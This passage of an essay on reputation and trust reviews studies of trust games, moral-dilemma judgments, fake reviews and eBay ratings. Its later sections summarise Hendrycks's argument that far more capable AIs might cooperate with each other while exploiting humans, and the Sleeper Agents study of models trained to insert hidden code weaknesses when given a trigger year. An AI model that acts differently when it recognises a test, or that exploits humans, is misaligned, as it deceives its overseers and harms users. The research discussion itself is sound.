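Akdeniz and van Veelen mention a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) in which people looked at photographs of players taken before an ultimatum game and guessed, better than chance, who had gone on to reject an unfair offer. This is evidence that a disposition can show in the face, though the disposition here is a readiness to take offence.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested predictions of cheating more directly. Strangers talked in small groups for up to half an hour. Each then played a prisoner's dilemma in private with every other member of the group and predicted what that person would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right about 57% of the time, although only 26% of choices were defections.

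That is impressive after such a short acquaintance, but it would not be enough in the trust game above. The figures imply that people expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. Cooperators were therefore trusted only about one and a half times as often as defectors, while the game requires more than three times as often.

Catching strangers in a lie seems to be harder still. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of some 200 documents on lie detection and found that people classified 54% of statements correctly. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. (Most of these experiments used strangers with little at stake, which may make liars unusually hard to catch.)

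Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a trustor waits for two independent signs of honesty, each of which is right 70% of the time. Committed trustees pass both tests 49% of the time and opportunists 9% of the time, a ratio of more than five to one. Committed trustees lose about half their potential business this way, but they still earn more on average than opportunists (0.98 compared with 0.54). This may be why people want to know a business partner for years, and why a scrupulous agent should welcome scrutiny that looks excessive. A computer program might do better by letting others read its code.

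Observers also have to worry that someone's apparent character is partly an act. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss an ultimatum game in which proposers could see which offers a responder had turned down before. Responders demanded more than when their decisions stayed private, so some were evidently building a reputation for toughness. But many rejected low offers even in private, which suggests that some of the toughness was real. Pretending to be committed is worthwhile only where some people really are, and Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a permanent struggle between the committed, the pretenders and those who have to tell them apart.

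### Trust in people who follow rules

A person's moral opinions might be another clue to their character. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that someone who judges acts only by their consequences is hard to trust, because they might decide to break a rule while dealing with you. Molly Crockett answered that we can't see what other people value, but can infer it from the judgements they make.

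*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this with the *footbridge dilemma*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants learned that another person either approved of pushing him, because it is better to save five lives than one, or disapproved, because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants then played a trust game with that person.

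In a version with real money and 144 participants, people entrusted 59% of their money to a person who had rejected the killing and 40% to one who had approved it. They also expected the first person to return a larger share, and 74% would have chosen that person as a partner. The preference was weaker but remained when the stranger would fall through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, so an aversion to violent people can't be the whole explanation.

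Further experiments showed that people don't always put more trust in someone who applies a rule rigidly. In the *switch dilemma*, diverting the trolley saves five people but kills one on another track, so the death is a side effect. People trusted both kinds of partner about equally, and in the larger of two experiments 64% preferred the one who would divert the trolley. In another dilemma, a trapped soldier begged his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. People entrusted 64% of their money to somebody who favoured a mercy killing and 51% to somebody who said that killing is just wrong. Everett and colleagues suggest that people look for partners who respect others and the obligations owed to them. If so, a scrupulous agent should earn more trust by refusing to betray anyone than by sticking to rules.

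The basic finding has held up in some later work. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets (2017), which succeeded. *The Adaptive Utility of Deontology* (2017) presented people's moral decisions differently and also found that those who reject sacrificial harm seem more trustworthy and likeable. The advantage may be limited to some qualities, though. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people associate rejecting such harm with warmth and accepting it with competence.

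*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these people deserve the extra trust. Trustors could send a trustee 20 cents, which tripled to 60. They sent it to 69% of trustees who had rejected the killing and 58% of those who had approved it. But the two groups returned almost the same share, 33% and 34% respectively, so trustors roughly got their 20 cents back from either. In a second experiment, people expected those who rejected the killing to give more to a stranger, but those who rejected it gave no more than the others.

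Only 72 people played as trustees in the first experiment, so it could have missed a modest difference in honesty. Capraro and colleagues also describe an earlier study, with hypothetical money, in which people who rejected the killing were no more trustworthy than others but did contribute more to a group project. Still, their results suggest that a person's opinion about trolleys is a poor guide to whether they will return 20 cents. This isn't surprising, because anyone can easily say that killing is wrong. But Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people who punish unfairness receive more trust and are more trustworthy. Punishing takes some effort or money, which may deter people who don't care about fairness.

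Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) posed a more serious challenge in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. They wrote 32 versions of a dilemma in which gas is leaking into a hospital ward and a doctor could divert it into a room with one soldier. Each of 930 participants played trust games with eight supposed partners, four who accepted sacrificing the soldier and four who rejected it, and had 10 credits to hand out in each game.

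Participants mostly trusted partners who agreed with them. Those who accepted the sacrifice gave about 2.7 more credits to partners who also accepted it, and those who rejected it gave about 1.5 more to partners who also rejected it. Because most participants accepted the sacrifice, partners who accepted it received more trust overall. Details of the dilemma, such as how many patients the doctor could save, had only small effects.

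Everett and colleagues looked for this kind of favouritism in their own data. In the footbridge dilemma, participants who approved of pushing the stranger usually trusted both kinds of partner equally, so agreement could not fully explain their trust. Bostyn and colleagues reply that they found favouritism even with the footbridge dilemma in a pilot study, and that it also appeared in later work by Everett and colleagues. They suspect that earlier researchers dismissed it too soon because most of the dilemmas in those studies were ones in which a majority rejects the sacrifice. An agent that refuses to do harm for a good cause can therefore expect trust from people who share its scruples, but may not get it from those who think the scruples lead to more deaths.

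### Cooperating without looking at the cost

Somebody who helps a friend without asking what the help will involve may seem more reliable than somebody who helps only after asking. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models why a partner would care whether someone asks first. In the paper's game, one player faces a temptation to cheat that is usually small but occasionally large, and can look at its size before deciding what to do. The other player sees whether they looked and can end the relationship.

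For example, suppose that cooperation earns each player 1 per round and that another round follows with probability 0.9, so the relationship is worth 10 to each. Cheating earns 2 in 90% of rounds and 20 in the other 10%. An opportunist who looks will cheat when the temptation is 20, because that is more than the relationship is worth. If the other player loses 15 when this happens, a round with such a partner is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 on average, so the other player should leave anyone who looks.

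Knowing this, even an opportunist does better by not looking. Looking would end the relationship and bring in at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, whereas cooperating blindly is worth 10. So even an agent without a conscience can commit to cooperating by refusing to look. This works only if the average temptation is smaller than the value of the relationship and the partner can tell who has looked. An opportunist who looked unnoticed, and cheated when the large temptation came up, could expect about 15.

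*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people help without calculating the cost in order to show that they can be trusted. In one experiment, participants could check the exact cost before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers measured how long participants took to decide. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they had decided. Observers placed more trust in helpers who didn't calculate than in those who did, and they were right to, because the uncalculating helpers went on to return more money.

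This would make uncalculating help a better signal than an opinion about trolley problems, but the evidence is shaky. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists only one replication, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), which failed.

If the effect is real, it puts careful agents at a disadvantage. A scrupulous agent can look at a temptation of 20 and turn it down, so looking does it no harm. Looking may even help, since an agent that knows what it will give up by keeping a promise can plan how to keep it. But a partner who can't see the agent's character sees only that it looked, and has the same reason to leave as if the agent were an opportunist.

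## Which scruples are rewarded, and towards whom

Observers and potential partners reward an agent for refusing to cheat only if they care about the potential victim. They reward what they value, which may not be what is right. An agent can therefore earn a good reputation while mistreating somebody none of its partners care about, and an agent that refuses to mistreat that person may get nothing for it.

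### One restraint, three victims

Suppose a pest-control firm refuses to use a poison that would save it $30 on every job but does $50 worth of harm wherever it ends up.

If the poison would stay in the house and make the customer ill, the customer has a selfish reason to pay for the firm's restraint. A customer who would otherwise expect to be poisoned will pay up to $50 more for a firm they trust completely. Partial trust can also be enough for the firm to recover its costs. For example, if knowing the firm's character raises the customer's estimate of the chance of a safe job by 60 percentage points, that knowledge is worth $30 to them.

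If the poison would drift next door, the customer loses nothing and has no selfish reason to pay extra to avoid it. But the neighbour can complain, warn others and hire a different firm. Suppose the neighbour has a 50% chance of tracing the harm, and the firm would then lose $80 in business. The expected loss is $40, so the firm does better not to use the poison. This depends on whether anyone listens to the neighbour. If the firm's customers belong to a different community and ignore the complaint, the firm might lose only $20. The expected loss is then $10, and the firm does better to use the poison.

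If the poison would run into a stream and kill the fish, the fish can't choose another firm or tell anyone what happened. Neither can infants, or people who will live beside the stream in a hundred years. Unless somebody else takes up their cause, the firm that spares them is $30 a job worse off than its rivals.

A scrupulous firm refuses in all three cases. A rival with scruples only towards its customers earns the same trust from them and saves $30 whenever the harm falls on fish. Customers who choose honest firms therefore favour scruples that protect customers, and scruples that protect those who can't speak for themselves can die out without hurting any firm's reputation.

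### Friends who want favouritism

People may even prefer a partner who cares less about strangers. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, asked 192 people to judge a woman who had to choose between helping a relative and a larger number of strangers. In one version, an engineer could spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. The table shows average ratings out of seven.

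| | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the two choices equally moral, but they expected the woman who put her family first to be a better friend and spouse. Participants in a later experiment rated people who favoured a vaccination charity over a grandson's car repairs as more altruistic but worse friends.

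This preference mostly disappeared when money was at stake, so impartial people are less likely to be passed over as business partners than as friends. In a trust game, participants could send up to 30 cents and sent about 18.5 on average, whether their partner was impartial or family-minded. In a prisoner's dilemma, a little over 70% cooperated with either. When asked which partner they preferred, 62% chose the family-minded one for the prisoner's dilemma, but there was no clear preference for the trust game.

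Neither choice in these stories involves cheating anyone. A scrupulous agent can be as generous to its friends as it likes, provided it doesn't wrong strangers on their behalf. The experiments did not examine the harder case in which a friend asks the agent to lie to a stranger.

### Reciprocity within the group

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people treat their own group, by default, as a system of indirect reciprocity. They expect help from fellow members and give it to keep a good name. People who help automatically sometimes miss a safe chance to be selfish, but losing their reputation would be worse.

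This theory predicts that people will stop favouring a fellow member who doesn't know that they belong to the same group, because that person has no reason to expect special treatment. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, tested this with 133 Japanese students in single-sex sessions. They grouped the students according to whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. Each student could then give a partner any part of 100 yen, and the experimenters doubled the amount given.

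When both partners knew each other's group, men gave a member of their own group about 14 yen more than they gave somebody whose group they didn't know, and women gave about 10 yen more. When the partner would not know the giver's group, women stopped favouring their own group but men did not. The prediction that favouritism would stop in this case did better in an earlier experiment, which Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) described in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* and in which one person divided a sum with another. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports that favouritism vanished when the recipient didn't know which group the giver belonged to.

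The students showed no spite in the 2009 experiment. They gave members of the other group about as much as they gave people whose group they didn't know. On this evidence, outsiders suffer from neglect more than hostility, like the neighbour whose complaint nobody passes on. (Groups based on a taste in paintings have no history of conflict, of course.)

How much a good record helps an outsider may depend on why people favour their own group. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes caring more about fellow members from expecting better behaviour from them. If people expect less of outsiders, an outsider can hope to be treated better by showing that outsiders also return favours and remember bad treatment. If people simply care less about outsiders, a good record may not help much.

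Later evidence on Yamagishi's theory is mixed. In Mifune and Yamagishi's *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (2015), 92 non-students favoured their own group only when both partners knew they shared it, and those who most feared being judged badly did so more. But Tateishi and Imada's *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that another team failed to replicate the link with fear. It also cites several experiments in which concern for reputation increased cooperation with outsiders as much as with fellow members. The evidence better supports the theory's claim that people expect fellow members to cooperate.

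Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether the recipient deserved the gift affected the ratings of donors who gave, and this effect was about six points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the rater's group than when both were outsiders. They found no such difference for donors who refused to give. People still seem to notice how outsiders treat each other, which is encouraging for an agent that hopes to earn a reputation beyond its own group.

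*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* notes that people generally earn less when they help only their own group than when everybody cooperates regardless of group. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a person who meets fellow members 30% of the time averages 0.6 per meeting if everyone helps only within their group, compared with 2 if everyone helps everyone. But if only one person starts helping outsiders, that person loses 1 each time and may get nothing back.

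### A good name for bad conduct

Groups can also reward conduct that does harm. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that almost any custom can be stable if people punish those who break it and also those who fail to punish.

For example, a village might require everyone to burn two sacks of grain a year. The villagers take five sacks from anyone who doesn't, and five from anyone who won't help punish an offender. Helping to punish uses up one sack. A villager who keeps the grain therefore saves two sacks but loses five, and one who burns it but refuses to punish an offender saves one but loses five. Nobody can gain by disobeying alone, although everyone would be two sacks better off without the custom. The incentive to obey doesn't depend on whether the custom does any good, so the same reasoning would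 apply if the custom were repairing a dam or raiding the next village.

The custom depends on punishing those who won't punish. Otherwise, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who cooperate but leave costly punishment to others can exploit those who carry it out. The result explains how a custom lasts but not how it begins, since the first villager to demand that everybody burn grain would have to punish the whole village. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, likewise found that norms can persist even if they make both individuals and their group worse off. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, suggest that institutions vary so much and owe so much to historical accident partly because many outcomes are stable.

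Reputation can serve as a punishment. Suppose a sales team overcharges elderly customers, and its members help only colleagues who keep quiet about it. If keeping quiet lowers a member's payoff by 1 and the team's help raises it by 3, an opportunist keeps quiet. A scrupulous member who reports the fraud loses the help and becomes known as disloyal. The team may shun this member precisely because it has judged their character correctly. As with the extortionist's firm character, a trait that earns an agent respect in its own circle may be bad for everybody else.

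An honest group member's best hope is an outside option, such as an employer who wants honest staff. Competition between groups may also help, because a group that destroys its own resources should lose ground to one that uses them. But a group that cheats only outsiders may grow richer by doing so, in which case competition gives it no reason to stop.

### Partners with nothing to offer

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that reciprocity could eventually exclude all humans. AIs about as capable as humans might gain by cooperating with us, but AIs far more capable than any human would probably gain little. Hendrycks notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens for much the same reason. These more capable AIs could still benefit from cooperating with each other, so reciprocity might flourish among them.

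Hendrycks similarly argues that groups that include humans will not outcompete groups made up only of AIs unless the humans add something. Partner choice leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two AIs make 12 together and split it evenly, so each can get 6 from another AI. If an AI and a human make 8 together, the human can keep at most 2 while still matching that offer. If they make 5, the human cannot match it even by giving up everything.

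Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but only if the better one's time is scarce. An AI with limited time that is a thousand times better than a human at research but only twice as good at gardening might do well to leave the gardening to the human. But if somebody can cheaply make another copy of the AI to do the gardening, the human may earn very little, perhaps less than the cost of food. The possibility of trade also doesn't protect humans if AIs could gain more by taking their land.

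An AI might earn an excellent reputation among other AIs by keeping every promise to them, and still exploit humans. Hendrycks doesn't think greater intelligence would reliably prevent this. Even if there are moral truths that AIs can discover, those truths might not favour humans, and AIs might not act on them. As protection, Hendrycks proposes well-designed training incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents.

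### Judging an agent by how it treats the weak

Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity is based only on what humans could offer in return. But third parties might care how an AI treats humans, because this could be evidence of how it would treat those third parties. An agent that spares somebody who can't retaliate has no obvious selfish reason to do so, unless others are watching.

In the pest-control example, suppose a customer could lose $200 if the firm were dishonest in some other way, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest. The customer then learns that the firm poisoned the stream and concludes that it has no scruples. The expected loss from dealing with the firm rises from $100 to $200, so the customer will want $100 off the price. Sparing the fish is then worth the $30 it costs the firm if the chance of discovery is above 30%. That may require an inspector, because the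 fish can't report the harm. The customer must also see a connection between killing fish and cheating people. If the discovery lowers the customer's estimate of the chance that the firm is honest only from 50% to 40%, it costs the firm $20, and using the poison pays even if everyone is sure to find out.

People do draw such conclusions about the treatment of other humans. Everett and colleagues also asked participants about a dilemma in which researchers could find a life-saving vaccine by injecting lab assistants with substances, killing some of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, 73% of participants cooperated with a partner who had rejected this, and 57% with one who had approved. Participants evidently thought a partner's attitude to harming these strangers was relevant.

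Their inference may have been wrong. Across this dilemma and the one about family, participants who favoured the greater number cooperated 77% of the time and the others 64%, partly because the others were reluctant to cooperate with partners who disagreed with them. Everett and colleagues found no evidence that people who reject such sacrifices are generally more cooperative. If partners learned this from experience, the reward for rejecting such sacrifices might disappear.

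These results also don't show that observers would draw the same conclusion if the victims were very unlike them. Hendrycks notes that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Yet few people would refuse to do business with somebody who eats beef, because they don't think it predicts how that person treats humans. AIs might likewise think that exploiting humans doesn't predict how an agent treats other AIs. They would have reason to care if the same scruples protected both humans and AIs, because an agent that exploited humans would then probably lack the scruples that protect AIs.

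Another reason to treat the weak well is that they may one day be strong. Children are the clearest example, since some victims of abuse in institutions have testified as adults and won compensation. But the prospect of being held to account years later did not prevent the abuse. If victims have a 1% chance of gaining power and learning what happened, an agent that can gain $30 by harming them has a selfish reason to refrain only if it would lose more than $3,000 in that event.

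The powerful also have to believe that the weak could rise, or that they themselves could fall. Hendrycks discusses the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing their own position in it. AIs that reasoned this way might protect humans, but Hendrycks observes that humans who try the experiment rarely consider that they could be a cow.

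The possibility that the weak will later gain power could even make matters worse for them. An opportunist that fears being held to account later can treat them well, but it can also destroy the records of its conduct or make sure that they never gain power. Both of these alternatives to good treatment become easier as the gap in power grows, which is when the weak most need protection.

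## Fake signals and opportunists with good records

An opportunist may want to destroy a bad record, but usually gains more from having a good one. Suppose a builder with fifty excellent reviews takes a large deposit and disappears. He may have written the reviews himself, which would make them a *false record*. Or every review may have been true, because he fitted fifty sound kitchens while waiting for a deposit worth stealing. Or the customer may never have read the reviews, and instead trusted him because of a *counterfeit display of character*, such as a moving speech about his father's standards of workmanship.

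Checking the reviews against receipts would expose invented ones. But even if the reviews are true, the customer needs evidence about the builder's motives to predict what he will do with a large deposit. The builder's own assurances are poor evidence, because a swindler can give them as easily as an honest man.

### When a signal stays honest

A signal separates honest agents from dishonest ones if only the honest gain by sending it. Let B be what an agent gains when others believe the signal, and K what the signal costs that agent. The signal stays honest if

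B(honest) > K(honest) and B(dishonest) < K(dishonest).

So faking must either cost the dishonest more than the signal costs the honest, or gain them less.

Advertising can signal honesty because dishonest sellers gain less from each new customer. In the section on partner choice, the honest garage expected to make 15 from each new customer and its rival 10, because the rival's customers left sooner. If the advertising needed to attract a customer costs 12, the honest garage makes 3 and the rival loses 2. At any cost between 10 and 15, only the honest garage profits from advertising.

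A guarantee can signal honesty because it costs dishonest agents more than honest ones. Suppose either garage could charge 5 more per job by promising to refund 20 if the repair fails. If 5% of the honest garage's repairs fail and 50% of its rival's do, the promise costs the honest garage 1 per job and the rival 10, so only the honest garage would gain by offering it. Honest agents therefore don't have to spend much on a signal, as long as it would be expensive to fake.

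In a one-off deal, dishonest agents usually gain more from being trusted than honest ones do. In the first section's trust game, an honest trustee earns 6 when trusted and an opportunist earns 12. Charging both the same fee can't separate them, because any fee high enough to deter the opportunist also deters the honest trustee. To separate them, a signal has to cost the opportunist more than 12 and the honest trustee less than 6.

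Bought reviews can fail on both counts. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) works out what an Amazon seller pays when a reviewer buys a product, gives it five stars and gets a refund. The seller loses the product and pays sales tax, a PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. The table compares two $25 products, one of which is cheaper to make because it is worse.

| | Worse product | Better product |
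|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $15 | $20 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8 | $3 |
| Extra sales needed to pay for the review | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The seller of the worse product pays less for the review and makes more from each customer it attracts. This comparison leaves out repeat business and later ratings, which could favour the better product. He et al. also cite a model in which good sellers buy most of the fake reviews if each further rise in a product's rating adds more to demand than the last. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which sellers buy them.

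Good character can be hard to fake if observers are perceptive. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) compares people who want to behave well with people who calculate when good behaviour will pay off. As in Yamagishi's theory, those who don't calculate are less likely to lose their reputation by wrongly assuming that nobody is watching. If partners can also judge motives accurately enough, actually being good is the most effective way to appear so.

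The same paper uses this idea to explain why people in experiments tend to cheat when they can gain from it, but only slightly. It suggests that people judge themselves as a wary partner would, and can still think well of themselves after cheating a little. Perceptive partners may therefore favour people who are mostly honest over those who are strictly honest.

### Opportunists who behave well for years

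An opportunist that is willing to wait can build a good record by cooperating, so it doesn't have to fake one. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed how long it may be willing to wait. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, which both know in advance. If each is certain that the other is an opportunist, they never cooperate. Both will defect in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

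Suppose the players are Ruth and Colin, and Colin thinks there is a small chance δ that Ruth always plays *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Ruth is actually an opportunist, and the following steps show why she will imitate tit for tat. The payoffs are those from the first section, rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 per round and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Betraying a cooperator is then worth 2, and the victim gets −0.5.

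1. If Ruth betrays Colin while he is cooperating, he learns that she is an opportunist. Both then defect until the end, so she gets at most 2.
2. If she cooperates with n rounds left, she loses at most 0.5 in this round. From the later rounds she can expect at least δ(n − 2) − 3.5, because Colin has reason to cooperate with somebody who may be playing tit for tat.
3. Cooperating is therefore better if δ(n − 2) − 4 > 2, or n > 6/δ + 2.

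If δ is 10%, Ruth keeps up the imitation at least until 62 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, she plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 938, and a longer game only adds to the rounds she plays this way. The limit is cautious, and in one of their examples Kreps and colleagues expected defection only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

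If Colin knows that Ruth is an opportunist but she isn't sure that he knows, she still has reason to pretend otherwise, and he profits by pretending to believe her.

A small chance of meeting an agent with real principles can make opportunists behave well for a long time. This benefits everyone who deals with them, but the principled agents who make it possible earn no more than their imitators. Both kinds of agent have identical records for most of the game, and near the end an opportunist can betray a partner who still trusts it.

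### Why a false reputation fades

Ruth can keep up her disguise because Colin sees everything she does and a single betrayal would give her away. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied what happens when partners see only uncertain evidence of an agent's conduct. One long-lived player meets a new partner each round. The long-lived player is either committed to behaving well or an opportunist who would gain by behaving badly. Cripps and colleagues proved that an opportunist's partners almost surely discover its type in the end.

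For example, suppose a careful cook produces a good meal 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. Diners are 99% sure that a certain cook is committed to taking care, and assume that an opportunist would be careless. One bad meal lowers their confidence only to 96%. If they had been only 50% sure, it would have fallen to 20%. A cook with an excellent reputation therefore risks little by being careless for one night, and an opportunist will take advantage of that. But about 15 careless nights will typically lower the diners' confidence from 99% to 50%.

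The opportunist can't solve this problem by resolving to take care every night. If diners expected both kinds of cook always to be careful, they would blame a bad meal on bad luck, and the opportunist would have no reason to take care.

An opportunist can still do well in the meantime. In an example that Cripps and colleagues analyse, a restaurant earns 2 a night if it takes care and diners order a full meal, and 3 if it is careless and they still order one. With the odds above, a patient cook could average at most about 1.67 if everybody knew the cook was an opportunist. If diners think the cook might be committed, a sufficiently patient opportunist can expect on opening night to average nearly 2.

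Diners' confidence in a truly committed cook tends to rise over time. So uncertain evidence may eventually serve scrupulous agents better than perfect evidence, which can let an opportunist keep up its disguise indefinitely. But the scrupulous agent has to survive until then, and its partners have to remember a long history.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the doubt about an agent's character. For example, if restaurants sometimes change hands without anyone noticing, diners can never be sure who is cooking, so an honest cook has to keep proving their honesty and an opportunist can keep exploiting the doubt.

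### When deceivers get better at it

The ability to deceive can itself evolve. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models individuals who inherit both their preferences and a level of cunning. Effort spent learning to deceive is not available for learning anything else. When a more cunning individual meets a less cunning one, she has some chance of deceiving him, and if she succeeds, she can make him believe anything about what she will do. If there is no deception, each sees the other's preferences, so an individual who likes to cooperate can recognise a defector and refuse.

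In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is stable only if

gain from defecting ≤ cost of cunning / chance that deception works,

and this must hold for every level of cunning. With the payoffs in the first section, defecting against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose cunning costs 0.5 per meeting and works 20% of the time. The right-hand side is 2.5, so cooperation survives, because a deceiver pays 0.5 for an average gain of 0.4. If deception works 40% of the time, the average gain rises to 0.8 and deceivers can invade.

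While cooperation is stable, nobody invests in cunning, and honest individuals do as well as anyone could. This lasts only until an easier or more reliable method of deception appears, after which the model has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin guess that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which individuals of differing cunning exploit one another.

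The good news depends on the strong assumption that individuals always see each other's preferences when there is no deception. Heller and Mohlin found that if individuals sometimes learn nothing about each other's preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is never stable, however much effort deception takes. Honest individuals could still survive as part of a cycle. The model also treats deceiving and seeing through deception as one skill. If learning to spot lies took less effort than learning to tell them, the honest would presumably do better.

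### What a good record is worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much buyers pay for a good record. They worked with a postcard dealer who had an eBay score of more than 2,000 and only one negative rating. The dealer opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name.

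Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from buyers' own experience with the dealer rather than his public record. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his own listings and 11% on the new accounts' listings.

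A premium of this size deters only some cheating. A seller who takes $15 for a lot and sends nothing gains as much as the premium would earn him in 12 or 13 sales. If he plans to quit before making that many sales, or thinks buyers won't notice one complaint, the premium gives him little reason to be honest.

Buyers may not notice complaints about a seller. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings for goods that didn't match their description, then sold 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. But buyers had good reason to care about complaints. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller already had one neutral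 or negative rating, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints.

Over longer periods, complaints do seem to hurt sellers. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating. After ten weeks at −8%, a seller would have about 27% of the weekly sales it would have had at 5%. Later complaints did much less damage and arrived 25% faster. This is consistent with sellers taking less care once they have less to lose, although some of the fall in sales could come from sellers becoming discouraged.

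Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. Some may have been using their good reputations to cheat buyers before leaving, as Ruth would near the end of her game. But a seller whose business is failing might also pack carelessly or post things late, and we can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

An accurate record can still be of little use to buyers. In an earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortacsu pointed out that people could build up good ratings on eBay by buying things before they started to sell. Resnick and colleagues explain that eBay combined members' ratings as buyers and as sellers, and that sellers risked little because they could wait for payment before sending anything. Good conduct as a buyer was therefore weak evidence of how someone would behave as a seller once buyers had paid.

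### Bought reviews

Sherry He and colleagues observed the trade in false records directly. In 2020 they found about 23 Facebook groups a day in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The groups averaged about 16,000 members and 568 requests from sellers a day. Because reviewers bought the products, Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. Sellers also asked them to write at length, add photographs and wait ten days before posting. For about 15% of products, sellers offered an extra payment, which averaged about $6.

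Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. Few of the products looked suspicious. As a group, they averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only 94 had been on sale for less than a month. When sellers began buying reviews, new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the increase in sales lasted longer.

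He and colleagues checked whether the reviews had caused the extra sales by using a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions missed the usual boost to their ratings, so they served as a comparison group. The researchers found that bought reviews substantially increased sales.

Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star ratings rose sharply, especially for newer products, apparently because customers had expected something better. This fits the cost calculation above, in which buying reviews is more profitable for sellers of poor goods, and counts against the theory that good sellers buy them to get started. Amazon eventually deleted about half of all the reviews these products had received, but took more than 100 days on average to do so. The typical recruiting campaign that He and colleagues observed lasted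 six days, so a seller could profit long before Amazon corrected its record.

Language models have since made the writing almost free. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that people could tell machine-written reviews from real ones only 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and that language models did no better. Cheaper writing makes less difference where a reviewer has to buy the product, because most of the $19.37 in the example pays for the product and the fees. It matters far more on sites where anyone can post a review and one person can post under many names.

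### AI models that recognise a test

Much of an AI model's record comes from tests that its developers or outside evaluators run before releasing it. A model that can recognise a test can behave differently elsewhere, even if its good test results are genuine. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built an extreme case by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert hidden weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model would have had a spotless record if evaluators had tested it only with 2023 prompts. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

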